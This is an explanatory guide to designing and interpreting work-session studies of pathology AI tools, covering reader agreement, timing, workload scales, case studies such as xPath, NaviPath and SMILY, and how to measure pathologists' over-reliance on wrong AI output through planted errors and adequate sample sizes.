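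The team also has to decide whether to score slides or cells. A pathologist can miss half the dividing cells in a tumour and still choose the right grade, or miss one and choose the wrong grade because the count is close to the cutoff between grades.

Agreement between readers is a separate outcome. The usual statistic is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

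Suppose two pathologists each call 90 of 100 tumours low grade. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 82. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is much less impressive than 88% agreement.

Pathologists can agree on the wrong answer, particularly if they all see the same AI output. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (2025) therefore also counts how many cases at least three of four pathologists got right. The study tested PathSearch, which finds similar slides from earlier patients. The four pathologists' mean accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.81 with the tool, but they all read without it first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

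### Timing, effort and confidence

Reading time needs a precise definition. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of AI for prostate scans, found that few studies reported reading time, and those that did defined it differently. AI cut it from 170 seconds to 66 in one study, but it rose from 4.03 minutes to 4.66 in another. In a work session, reading time should include the time spent checking the AI's output.

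A few very long readings can distort the average reading time. One solution is to analyse the logarithm of each time, as *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) did for eight pathologists who diagnosed cases with and without AI. The result is a ratio, where 0.8 would mean that readings took 20% less time with AI.

The percentage of time saved is relative to the reading time without AI. If AI cuts a reading from 100 seconds to 80, the saving is 20%. Dividing the 20 seconds saved by the 80 seconds with AI would give 25% and exaggerate the benefit.

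The usual questionnaire for effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction, used it. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number always means a heavier load. Participants easily get this the wrong way round, and the form in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of doctors in kidney medicine and obstetrics, includes a reminder to check the direction.

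In the original method, people also compare the six scales in pairs and choose which of each pair mattered more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times they choose it, divided by 15. Suppose a pathologist rates mental demand 80 (chosen five times), effort 70 (four times), time pressure 50 (three times), performance 40 (twice), frustration 30 (once) and physical demand 20 (never). The weighted score is 62.7. The plain average, which many researchers use instead, is 48.3, so a report has to state which method the team used.

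None of the three tools compared below has a full NASA-TLX score. NaviPath's team asked about mental demand and frustration, SMILY's team asked about effort and frustration, and xPath's team wrote its own questions about effort and workload. The ratings can show which system people found harder within each study, but not which of the three tools was easiest.

The System Usability Scale measures ease of use. Users rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. Half the statements are favourable, such as that the system is easy to use, and half are unfavourable, such as that it is cumbersome. The researcher subtracts 1 from each favourable rating, subtracts each unfavourable rating from 5, then adds up the results and multiplies by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. Someone who gives every favourable statement a 4 and every unfavourable one a 2 scores the system at 75. A score above 68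 is above average, according to *Training of Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery Residents in Virtual Surgical Planning*. But a tool that suggests wrong grades could still score 90, because none of the statements is about whether its output is right.

The team should ask pathologists to rate their confidence after every case, for example on the lung study's scale from 1 to 10. These ratings are easy to collect but also easy to misread, so the team should average them separately for right and wrong diagnoses. If confidence rises only when pathologists are right, the tool may spare them some needless doubt. If it rises just as much when they are wrong, they may be less likely to order the stain that would have revealed the mistake.

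### How close each measure is to the patient

When pathologists doubt a diagnosis, they may order extra stains or seek a second opinion. In a session, the researcher can ask after each case which tests the pathologist would order and whether they would show the slide to a colleague. In hospitals, the team can count the orders. Browning and colleagues found that prostate cases reported with AI were less likely to need antibody stains, with odds ratios of 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33 at the three English hospitals. The odds are the number of cases that needed a stain divided by the number that didn't. At a hospital that used to stain half its cases, an odds ratio of 0.50 would mean staining a third.

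At one of the hospitals, the average time to issue a report also fell by 30.1 hours when pathologists saw the AI's output as they read. Reading a biopsy takes far less than 30 hours, so faster reading can't account for the drop. Less time waiting for stains probably explains some of it. A session that measured only time at the screen would have missed this benefit.

In 1991, Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury proposed six levels for judging diagnostic imaging, from image quality to benefit to society. These levels also apply to pathology AI.

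| Level | What it asks | What a work session can measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Does the system produce usable images and output? | Failed or slow loading, unreadable overlays |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Are the diagnoses right? | Agreement with the reference, sensitivity, specificity, precision |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does the output change the pathologist's judgement? | Changed diagnoses, confidence, stains and second opinions requested |
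| 4. Treatment | Does the patient's treatment change? | Only a clinician's opinion on what they would have done |
| 5. Patient outcome | Do patients live longer or better? | Nothing |
| 6. Society | Is the benefit worth the cost? | Reading time, as one part of a cost estimate |

Agreement between readers fits best at level 2, as long as the team also reports accuracy. Effort and usability don't fit any level because they describe the pathologist's experience. They still matter, since people tend to stop using a tool that exhausts them, but they are less directly related to patient care than any measure of the diagnosis.

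A gain at one level can lead to a gain at the next but doesn't guarantee it. In the English study, pathologists diagnosed biopsies from 386 patients before seeing the AI's output. After seeing it, they changed the diagnosis or Grade Group for 21 of these patients, and the change could have affected treatment for only five.

A result from a higher level is not automatically better evidence. For example, pathologists' confidence is on level 3, but raising it without improving accuracy could do harm. Most work sessions should therefore aim for good evidence on level 2, which covers accuracy, and treat results from higher levels as hints.

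### xPath: more correct grades, longer readings

In the xPath sessions, pathologists graded 7 of 12 cases (58%) correctly with the plain viewer and 17 of 20 (85%) with xPath, the AI tool. They graded four cases too low and one too high with the viewer, and three too low with xPath. The difference in accuracy probably overstates the tool's benefit, because the pathologists who worked fastest did most of the xPath readings.

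Gu and colleagues traced all three xPath errors to features the AI had missed. The pathologists had concentrated mostly on the evidence it displayed and didn't notice what was missing. One of them described getting "caught up in looking at the boxes" and forgetting to examine the rest of the case. Even so, undergrading was less common with xPath (15% of readings) than with the viewer (33%), so the tool may have prevented more of these errors than it caused.

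Participants took an average of 7 minutes 13 seconds per case with xPath, 1 minute 17 seconds longer than with the viewer. They still did their usual search, then clicked through the AI's findings, compared each with the slide and sometimes overruled the AI. One said that the AI's "competing opinions" on whether a cell was dividing meant they had to look more closely. The gap might have been wider without the session time limit, since three participants said they wanted more time to examine the whole slide.

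Some of this extra work was useful. When the count of dividing cells was close to the threshold for a higher grade, participants kept searching. One participant had a count of 19 from the AI's findings, one short of grade 3, and found five more.

The ratings all favoured xPath. Participants gave it 5.83 out of 7 for reducing their workload, against 2.17 for the viewer, and all 12 preferred it, nine of them "totally". They also rated it as needing less effort, but the size of that difference is doubtful. The published averages are 3.67 for the viewer and 0.91 for xPath, on a scale that starts at 1, so either the xPath number or the description of the scale must be wrong.

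Participants rated their confidence in their diagnoses with xPath at 6 out of 7. The team didn't ask them to rate their confidence with the viewer, so there is no way to tell whether xPath made them more confident.

### NaviPath: more dividing cells found

Gu and colleagues scored NaviPath by individual cells and compared three conditions.

| Median score | Pathologist with viewer | Pathologist with NaviPath | AI alone |
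|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Precision | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

According to the reference labels, the typical participant using the viewer found about one in seven dividing cells, and two-thirds of the cells they reported weren't dividing. Both scores improved greatly with NaviPath. But most participants were residents, and a tool has much more room to help people who miss six out of seven dividing cells than it would have with experts.

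The average reading took 10 minutes 27 seconds with the viewer and 13 minutes 8 seconds with NaviPath. The team couldn't rule out chance as the reason for the difference, but there was no sign that NaviPath saved time.

The paper nevertheless describes NaviPath as more efficient, because participants "saw" 0.028 dividing cells per second with it and 0.012 without. This measure counts every dividing cell in the areas a participant visited, whether or not they recognised it. Gu and colleagues chose it so that differences in skill wouldn't affect the result. But a participant whom the tool took straight to a crowded area would score well even if they recognised none of the dividing cells there.

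The measure is easier to understand as two numbers multiplied together:

cells seen per second = cells per field × fields viewed per second.

Participants visited areas with an average of 0.167 dividing cells per high-power field with the viewer and 1.196 with NaviPath, about seven times as many. They saw only 2.3 times as many dividing cells per second with NaviPath, so they must have moved through fields at roughly a third of their speed with the viewer. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that the whole gain came from NaviPath directing participants to areas with more dividing cells.

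Finding areas crowded with dividing cells is useful because a pathologist who counts in the wrong place may give a tumour too low a grade. To measure efficiency, though, a team should calculate how many dividing cells a participant correctly reports per minute, and give the accuracy of the final count alongside this rate.

Participants reported much less mental effort with NaviPath (2.93 out of 7, against 5.13) and less frustration (2.40 against 4.07). Their confidence rose from 4.21 to 5.93. One participant said that when they were about 90% sure of a cell, a 100% confidence score from the AI made them more confident. This is reassuring only if the AI is usually right about the cells that pathologists find difficult.

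Participants gave their lowest usefulness rating, 4.93 out of 7, to the cues at the edge of the screen that let them jump to the next recommended region. Some liked the shortcut, but one pointed out that the rules require counting in ten consecutive fields, and that after a jump it was unclear whether the fields were still consecutive. Counting in fields that aren't consecutive could lead to the wrong grade even if a pathologist finds every dividing cell and so has perfect recall. Suppose the ten most crowded fields in a meningioma are scattered across the slide and contain three dividing cells each, while the ten consecutive fields with the most dividing cells contain 12 in total. Jumping between the crowded fields gives a count of 30, which means grade 3, but the correct count of 12 means grade 2.

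### SMILY: higher trust, no detected change in accuracy

In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019), 12 pathologists each assessed three prostate images with SMILY and three with a simpler image search that lacked SMILY's controls for refining results.

The pathologists rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for the diagnosis (4.7 out of 7, against 3.7) and said the work took slightly less effort (2.8 against 3.3). They also considered SMILY more capable (6 against 4.7) and were far more willing to use it in practice (5.58 against 2.67). All 12 preferred it, but the researchers detected no effect on accuracy or confidence.

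Cai and colleagues describe this as an improvement "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy". With 36 readings per system, the study could easily have missed a small loss or gain, and they say that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial. The ratings show that pathologists liked having control over the search, perhaps because it helped them think, as several said, but the study doesn't show that their diagnoses improved.

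The logs showed a difference in speed that the ratings would have hidden. Participants took a median of 86 seconds each time they refined a search by marking examples, but only 15 seconds when they used sliders for features such as fused glands. A developer who wanted to make SMILY faster could start with the example-marking tool.

### Less effort didn't mean less time

Pathologists reported less effort with both xPath and NaviPath, but they took longer. Their average time increased by 22% with xPath and 26% with NaviPath.

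The most likely explanation is that the AI replaced a tedious task with an easier one. Searching a slide for tiny cells requires constant attention, and most of what the pathologist looks at is irrelevant. Deciding whether a marked cell is dividing takes less concentration, but there may be dozens of marked cells. One xPath participant said that with the viewer they spent much more time "crawling around the slide". That may well have been true of the search, but on average participants spent more time checking marked cells than they saved on searching. People judge effort partly by how unpleasant the work was, so their ratings can't replace measured times.

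Other explanations are possible. Participants were new to the AI tools, and practice might have made them faster. They also knew which system was the new one, and may have rated it generously to please the researchers who had built it.

The difference matters because hospitals often hope that AI will let them report more cases. At the average speeds, a pathologist would get through ten of xPath's small cases in an hour with the viewer and eight with xPath. If less effort leaves pathologists less tired, they might make fewer mistakes late in the day, which could make up for the lost time. A one-hour session can't test this, so a team that wants to claim such a benefit should have pathologists read for several hours and compare their accuracy at the start and the end.

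AI doesn't always slow pathologists down. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), they were faster, more accurate and more confident with AI assistance. They saw a probability score and a heatmap, so they probably had much less to check than xPath's users, who could go through a list of evidence for every grading criterion.

### Why the AI needs a score of its own

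To know what pathologists and AI achieve together, a team needs results for the pathologist alone, the pathologist with AI, and the AI alone. Without the AI-alone result, the team can't tell whether the pathologist improved on the AI's answer or copied it.

In the xPath study, for example, Gu and colleagues report how well the AI detected individual features, but not how often its suggested grades were correct, so the pathologists' 17 correct grades out of 20 can't be compared with the AI's own accuracy. If the AI had suggested the right grade in five of the six test cases, pathologists who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 83%, almost the same as the 85% the participants actually achieved. If it had been right in only three, the participants would have had to correct many of its mistakes. These possibilities have very different implications for safety, and the team could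 have told them apart by running the software on the six cases.

NaviPath compares less favorably with the AI alone than with the viewer. On average, participants with NaviPath had 20% higher recall than the AI in relative terms (0.61 against 0.51) and 22% higher precision, but these differences could be due to chance. Since the AI was scored only on the areas that participants visited, a fairer test would let it choose its own ten fields, count the dividing cells and produce a grade, as the pathologist has to.

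If the AI is very accurate, pathologists could raise their scores a lot by agreeing with it every time. In the 2026 lung study, for example, the predictions that pathologists saw were right in about 96% to 99% of cases, depending on the task. With an AI this accurate, the team needs to look separately at the few cases where it was wrong, because they barely affect the average score.

### An assistant that drafts reports

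Newer tools write text, and researchers have mostly tested them without having pathologists use them. *DALPHIN* (2026) compares conversational copilots with pathologists working without them. In *TeamPath* (2025), the AI corrected answers that pathologists had already given, so the study couldn't test whether they would have accepted the corrections. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, a review, found limited evidence on how report-writing tools affect efficiency or consistency.

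*Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs* is a small timing study of a language model that drafts reports on flow cytometry, which measures markers on single cells as they pass a laser and helps diagnose leukaemia and lymphoma. One pathologist timed the work on 20 cases. Starting from the AI's draft cut the time by 29% on average and by more than half in eight cases, but three cases took longer. The first ten cases took about as long as the last ten, so practice probably doesn't explain the saving.

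The pathologist rated 17 of the drafts as perfect and the other three as helpful. Those three were the ones that took longer, which suggests that correcting a draft that needs real changes can be slower than writing from scratch. But the pathologist also found minor invented details in seven drafts, so at least four of the drafts rated perfect contained one, which shows that a helpfulness rating doesn't measure accuracy. A team testing such a tool should have someone else check the signed reports for errors, because an invented detail does the most harm when the pathologist misses it.

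The time saving may also depend on how much checking the task needs. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases outside pathology. They considered the drafts about as good as their own writing but didn't report a significant time saving, since they were still responsible for every statement and had to verify it. Pathologists who use an AI to draft a report on a slide would have much the same problem. They can edit a sentence in seconds, but they may have to search the slide again to confirm that it's true.

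### The lymph-node pilot: claims from feedback

After testing their AI on stored slides, Fayzullin and colleagues gave it to two experienced pathologists. Each read 15 lymph-node slides without AI and 15 different ones on which the AI had coloured the tumour. Each set had eight slides with metastases, four of them small.

The median time per slide was 15 seconds without AI and 14 with it for the first pathologist, and 25 and 22 seconds for the second. Neither difference was statistically significant. The first pathologist was quicker with AI on slides with metastases, and the second on normal slides. Every pathologist used AI on the same set of slides and read the other set without it, so the times might also differ because one set was slightly easier.

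Both pathologists found the metastases on all the slides, with or without AI, so the AI could not have improved their accuracy. Fayzullin and colleagues sensibly conclude that when a slide takes only about 20 seconds to review, preventing missed tumours matters more than saving time.

The paper's abstract describes the AI as a valuable second opinion that increased diagnostic confidence and reduced the need to consult colleagues. These claims are based on very positive feedback from the pathologists. The paper doesn't report confidence ratings or the number of consultations, with or without AI. Seven of its 17 authors work for Medical Neuronets, a Moscow company, which is another reason to want such measurements. Positive feedback like this is common. In *Closing the gap in the clinical adoption of computational pathology*, for example, four of five pathologists said that a system for bringing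 AI results into their usual software could be very helpful in practice.

The feedback in the Moscow study contains one useful claim that would be easy to test. Both pathologists noticed a deposit of 0.14 by 0.06 mm that the AI had coloured, and called it "easy to miss" because it resembled harmless immune cells. The team could show the slide to 20 other pathologists, half with the colouring and half without, mix it with ordinary slides so that nobody expects it, and count how many in each group find the deposit. It could also ask everyone how sure they are and whether they would consult a colleague.

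## Checking whether pathologists follow the AI when it is wrong

The Moscow AI that coloured an easy-to-miss deposit also flagged 27 slides that contained no metastases. A pathologist who believed it on one of those slides would report cancer in a healthy lymph node. Pathologists can also over-rely on an AI by failing to search where it has marked nothing, which probably explains xPath's three wrong grades. Psychologists call the tendency behind both errors automation bias.

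A tumour the AI misses is harder to catch than a false finding, because the pathologist has no marked spot to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in an experiment with breast X-rays, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

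### How a better average can hide new mistakes

In one task in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, pathologists judged whether treatment before surgery had removed all of a breast tumour. Without AI, they got 11.1% of readings wrong. With AI, they corrected errors in 8.5% of all readings but made new ones in 2.2%, which left 4.8% wrong. The error rate fell by more than half, but nearly half of the remaining errors were ones they hadn't made without AI.

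*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) looked at such errors slide by slide. Eight pathologists in France each read 115 throat biopsies with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. The AI gave a diagnosis for the whole slide, a heatmap and a confidence score. In 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer, the pathologists missed about 54 cancers without AI and 35 with it. But five of those 35 were cancers the same pathologist had correctly diagnosed without AI.

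The AI was wrong in 19 of the 35 misses. In almost all the others, it correctly identified the cancer, but the pathologist overruled it and chose a precancerous change. Under-reliance on the AI therefore caused nearly as many misses here as over-reliance, and a team that worries only about over-reliance could easily overlook it.

### Counting changes in both directions

To separate new mistakes from corrected ones, the team records each pathologist's diagnosis before and after they see the AI output and compares both with the reference diagnosis. Suppose 70 of the pathologists' 100 readings are right at first. After seeing the AI output, they change 12 from wrong to right and five from right to wrong.

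| | Right after AI | Wrong after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right before AI | 65 | 5 |
| Wrong before AI | 12 | 18 |

If a report gives only the rise in accuracy from 70% to 77%, readers won't see the five new errors. How serious those errors look depends on the denominator. They are 5% of all 100 readings and 7% of the 70 that were right at first. But suppose the AI was wrong in 20 of the 100 readings, and the pathologists had initially been right in ten of those 20. They then gave up a correct diagnosis in five of the ten readings where the AI could have misled them, or 50%. This rate is the best measure of over-reliance, because the other two fall as the AI improves, even if pathologists follow its mistakes just as readily.

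The two kinds of change may also differ in importance. Twelve corrections between neighbouring grades wouldn't make up for five missed cancers, so the team should list each right-to-wrong change with its likely effect on treatment.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* defines harm from the AI as a case in which a pathologist who was right without the AI adopted its wrong prediction. This excludes cases that the pathologist also got wrong without the AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the trial's readings, and the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of them (22%). In 22 they kept a diagnosis they had already got right, and in four they corrected their own earlier mistake. The other 94 can't all count as harm, because the pathologists would probably have got some of them wrong anyway.

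A liver cancer study from 2020, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, suggests that pathologists rely on the AI most when a case is hard. On grade 3 tumours, they were right 76% of the time without the AI, 95% with it when it was right and 31% with it when it was wrong. On the easier grades 1 and 2, the figures were 92%, 98% and 65%. Slides the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people, so a fairer comparison would use unaided readings of those same slides.

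### Planting errors, and how many

A good AI makes few mistakes, so a short session may contain none. If an AI is right in 96% of cases, the chance of seeing at least one error in six cases is about 22%. The Impetus team reported no automation bias, but a team can't learn much about this bias unless the AI makes enough errors for pathologists to follow. The solution is to include cases that the AI is known to get wrong.

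Marzahl (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable*, planted errors in computer-made labels of dividing cells by removing 149 correct labels, a fifth of the total, and adding 149 false ones. Participants knew that a computer had made the labels but not that some were deliberately wrong. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* that the participants failed to reject a significant number of the false labels.

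The order of the cases matters too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The 30% error rate in the later suggestions is far higher than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists would be misled in practice.

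The rarer the problem a team wants to detect, the more errors it needs to plant. If pathologists follow 10% of the AI's mistakes and 12 participants each see one planted error, the chance that at least one of them follows it is about 72%. With two errors each, the chance is 92%. A team that wants to test both forms of over-reliance could therefore plant two false findings and two missed tumours per person. To keep the AI believable, these errors should make up no more than about a fifth of the cases, so each person needs at least 20 slides. That is feasible for lymph nodes, which take about a minute each, but not for xPath's six-minute cases. For slower tasks, the team could use small cropped images or hold a separate session.

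These percentages assume that each reading is an independent chance to go wrong. Readings of the same planted error may not be independent, because how many people it fools depends on how obvious it is, so different participants should see different errors. The team should choose errors that the AI really made on stored slides, and tumours that pathologists normally find without help. The team should tell participants about the planted errors afterwards and make sure that none reaches a real patient's report.

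*Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology*, a 2024 review, warns that after long use of a tool that performs well, pathologists may focus too much on what it highlights. An hour-long session is too short for that habit to form, so even a well-designed one may underestimate how often pathologists follow the AI when it is wrong.

### How a first diagnosis changes the reading

A team can record the pathologist's diagnosis before the AI output is shown in two ways, and both have drawbacks. In the first, the pathologist enters a diagnosis, sees the AI output and then gives a final answer in the same sitting. The team can see exactly what changed, but a pathologist who knows that a comparison is coming may read the case differently.

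Browning and colleagues used this method at two of their three English hospitals. At one of them, pathologists called 9.2% of cases suspicious but not conclusive when they had to commit to a report before seeing the AI's output, compared with 6.0% before the AI was introduced and 3.9% when they could look at its output at any time. This pattern may be due to chance, but Browning and colleagues also suggest that pathologists were overthinking cases so that the AI wouldn't show them to be wrong. The pathologist who left a doubtful area for the AI to flag had the opposite reaction. Either reaction makes the first diagnosis a poor guide to what the pathologist would have done without the AI.

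Asking pathologists for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's can also make over-reliance look rarer than it would be in practice. To follow the AI, they have to abandon an answer they have just committed to and might never have formed if they had seen the AI's first.

The alternative is to hold two sessions, one without AI and one with it, separated by a washout. Reading with AI is then more natural, but people can change their minds without AI, as some of the Ohio pathologists did when they saw the same slides a year later. If the only choices are cancer and benign, anyone who switches to a wrong answer on a slide that the AI got wrong will match the AI, whether or not the AI caused the switch. Having a few participants read the slides twice without AI would show how many changes to expect anyway.

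### The study of 32 pathology professionals

For *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), Gu, Yang and colleagues recruited 32 people from ten American medical centres: 12 specialists, six general pathologists, ten residents and four medical students. Each person marked dividing cells in 48 small images of meningiomas, which contained 88 such cells. Three months later, they marked the same images again with an AI that drew boxes around likely dividing cells. The researchers rotated, flipped and shuffled the images to make them harder to remember.

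Three people hardly used the AI. For the reliance analysis, the researchers took 25 of the others, who had mostly kept the AI at one of two sensitivity settings. They calculated two rates:

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / (correct answers kept + correct answers given up)

relative AI reliance = corrections accepted / (corrections accepted + corrections refused).

The first measure covers cells that the participant had got right and the AI got wrong. It averaged 0.74, so participants gave up about a quarter of these correct answers. The second covers cells that the participant had got wrong and the AI got right, and it averaged 0.78.

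The researchers then combined the answers of randomly chosen groups of three and kept only the cells that at least two people had marked. Self-reliance rose to 0.96 and AI reliance to 0.85. Voting can remove a mistake only if most of the group avoids it. Some participants accepted the AI's false boxes, but rarely more than half did, so voting usually removed them.

The effect on accuracy was weaker. Precision was 0.82 for one person with AI and 0.90 for groups of three, but the improvement over one person was statistically significant only for groups of five or more. Recall rose from 0.82 to 0.84, which could be due to chance. The AI alone had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.84, so a hospital that needed only the cell count would have gained little from using three pathologists rather than the software alone.

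Everyone used the AI second, and after the first session participants could study a report of their own mistakes for two weeks, so some of their changes may reflect learning. The groups also never met, so the study can't show what would happen if a senior pathologist argued for the AI's answer.

### Time pressure and tumour-cell estimates

Before some genetic tests, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, because too few can produce a false negative. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, made this estimate for 20 images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with it. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred as time ran out. The AI was very accurate on only about half the images, so the researchers didn't need to plant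 errors.

The estimates improved with AI on average. Without the countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. However, an estimate on the wrong side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, could affect a patient's test. In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, participants switched sides of this threshold to agree with the AI. They were right to do so in 29 readings but wrong in 38.

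The paper's 7% rate of automation bias comes from the 38 harmful switches. Its denominator includes all the readings in which the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, people must have followed it more than 7% of the time. But the AI may not have caused every switch, since someone whose first estimate was 24% might have written 26% two weeks later without it.

Participants didn't have to accept the AI's number outright to be misled. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a weighted average:

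final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own first estimate + *w* × AI estimate.

Pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.44, so a pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%, on the other side of the threshold. This pull towards a number they have just seen is called anchoring.

Under the countdown, the weight pathologists gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 readings both with and without the countdown, but the final estimates in those readings were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. With only 19 readings in each group, this difference is weak evidence. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy day, when a pathologist can spend longer on one case by taking time from another.

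More experienced participants relied less on the AI. A 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reports a similar pattern. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points among all participants but by 9.6 among students.

The companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, appears to use the same 28 people and the same readings, so it isn't independent confirmation. It studies confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in participants' final estimates when the AI made a similar mistake to theirs, and 0.43 when its estimate was more than 15 points from theirs. Participants were also more confident when the AI shared their mistake (3.87 out of 5, against 3.24). The countdown seemed to weaken the effect.

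Rosbach and colleagues selected the readings with shared mistakes partly by whether the final estimate was wrong in the same direction, which may exaggerate the AI's influence. The confidence result still matters for a work session because a pathologist who is wrong both before and after seeing the AI's output may become more confident in the mistake, and a count of changed answers would not show this. So the team should also record confidence and planned tests before and after the pathologist sees the output.

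### Which remedies have evidence

| Remedy | Cost in time | Tested with pathologists? |
|---|---|---|
| Show the AI output after a first diagnosis | A second look at every case, plus any discussion of disagreements | Used on 386 real cases, but not compared with immediate output for over-reliance |
| Let pathologists switch the AI off or adjust its sensitivity | No slowdown detected: 23 minutes for 48 images, against 25 without AI | Available in the 32-person study, but not tested separately |
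| Explain each AI finding | About four seconds per explanation opened | Available in the same study, where 14 of 29 people never opened one |
| Show the AI's confidence | Not measured | Shown to the eight French pathologists, but not compared with hiding it |
| Take a majority vote of three | About three times the reading time, plus coordination | Yes, by combining separate answers afterwards |
| Show the five most suspicious areas of a negative slide | About 20 seconds if each area takes four | No, only proposed after the Impetus sessions |

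The most natural remedy for false findings is to show the AI's output only after the pathologist has formed an opinion, since the pathologist then has a view to defend. This can take a lot of time, though. In the English study, more than a third of the cases needed formal review because the pathologist and the AI disagreed. Another hospital gave up on this stage after 11 cases because the data entry and reviews took too long. Much of that work was for research, so a simple button that reveals the AI's output would take far less time.

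Eight of the 29 people who used the AI in the 32-person study already worked this way, keeping it off for more than three-quarters of the time and turning it on briefly for each image. Comparing their mistakes with those of the other 21 would be an easy first test, although people who choose to work like this may be more careful anyway. Gu and colleagues warn that forcing everyone to wait before using the AI could make pathologists dislike it and reject its correct advice too.

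Adjusting the sensitivity only trades missed tumours against false findings. About half of the 29 users chose the highest setting for most images.

Low confidence scores could have warned pathologists in the French study, because all six cancers that misled both the AI and a pathologist had them. But the less experienced pathologists followed the AI on these slides anyway, despite a video tutorial and a written guide. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up warning for low-confidence predictions, but they haven't tested it. The warning would have to be rare, because pathologists would probably learn to dismiss a frequent one.

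None of these remedies helps much when the AI misses a tumour with high confidence. Showing pathologists the five most suspicious areas of a slide the AI calls negative might help, but it could also persuade them that they need to check only those five. A team could test this with slides on which the missed tumour lies outside all five areas, showing one half of the participants the areas and the other half an ordinary negative result. If the first group finds fewer of the tumours, showing the areas has made the problem worse.

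## What small samples can and cannot show

A team with 12 pathologists could run that comparison with six people in each group. If four of the six who saw the five areas found the missed tumour, and five of the other six did, the difference of one person could easily be chance. But if even one pathologist overlooked the areas because the software hid them behind a menu, the team would have found a fault worth fixing. A small group can therefore reveal a problem even when it is far too small to measure how much a tool helps or harms.

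### The chance of finding a problem

Suppose that a fault in the software trips up a share *p* of all pathologists. Each participant then has a chance of 1 − *p* of avoiding it. If the *n* participants don't influence one another, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one runs into it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 12 participants, a fault that affects 10% of pathologists has a 72% chance of appearing at least once, and a fault that affects 5% has a 46% chance. A team would need 45 participants for a 90% chance of seeing the rarer fault.

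Real sessions do worse than this. Nielsen and Landauer (1993) point out in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* that a participant has to experience the problem and the researcher then has to notice it. If researchers notice the 10% fault in only 70% of the participants who encounter it, the chance of finding it with 12 participants falls from 72% to 58%.

The formula also holds only if everyone does the same tasks, but pathologists in a work session often read different slides. xPath's 12 participants divided their 20 AI readings among six cases, or about three per case. If a fault appears in only one of those cases and affects 10% of the people who read that case, three readings have a 27% chance of revealing it. Some of the most dangerous failures are of this kind, such as trusting that an area of a slide is clear when the AI has missed a tumour there.

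### Are five users enough?

The best-known rule about sample size comes from the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, who argued in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000) that five users find about 85% of the problems in a design and that watching more users is a waste of time.

The slogan "five users are enough" leaves out Nielsen's advice on repeated testing and different user groups. Nielsen advised a team that could afford 15 users to run three tests with five users each and fix the design after each test. The second test would show whether the fixes had worked and would find most of the problems the first had missed. If two groups used a product differently, Nielsen advised testing three or four people from each, which in pathology might mean three or four residents and as many specialists.

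The formula gives 85% if a typical problem affects 31% of users, the average Nielsen and Landauer found across 11 earlier studies. Researchers watched users in only five of those studies. In the other six, evaluators inspected the interface for faults themselves. The share ranged from 12% to 58%. It was lowest for an office package with a spreadsheet and other programs, where 15 participants ran into 145 problems and 76 of them affected only one participant each. At 12%, five users would find 47% of the problems. A pathology tool with several kinds of AI output and a report form is probably closer to the office package than to a simple website.

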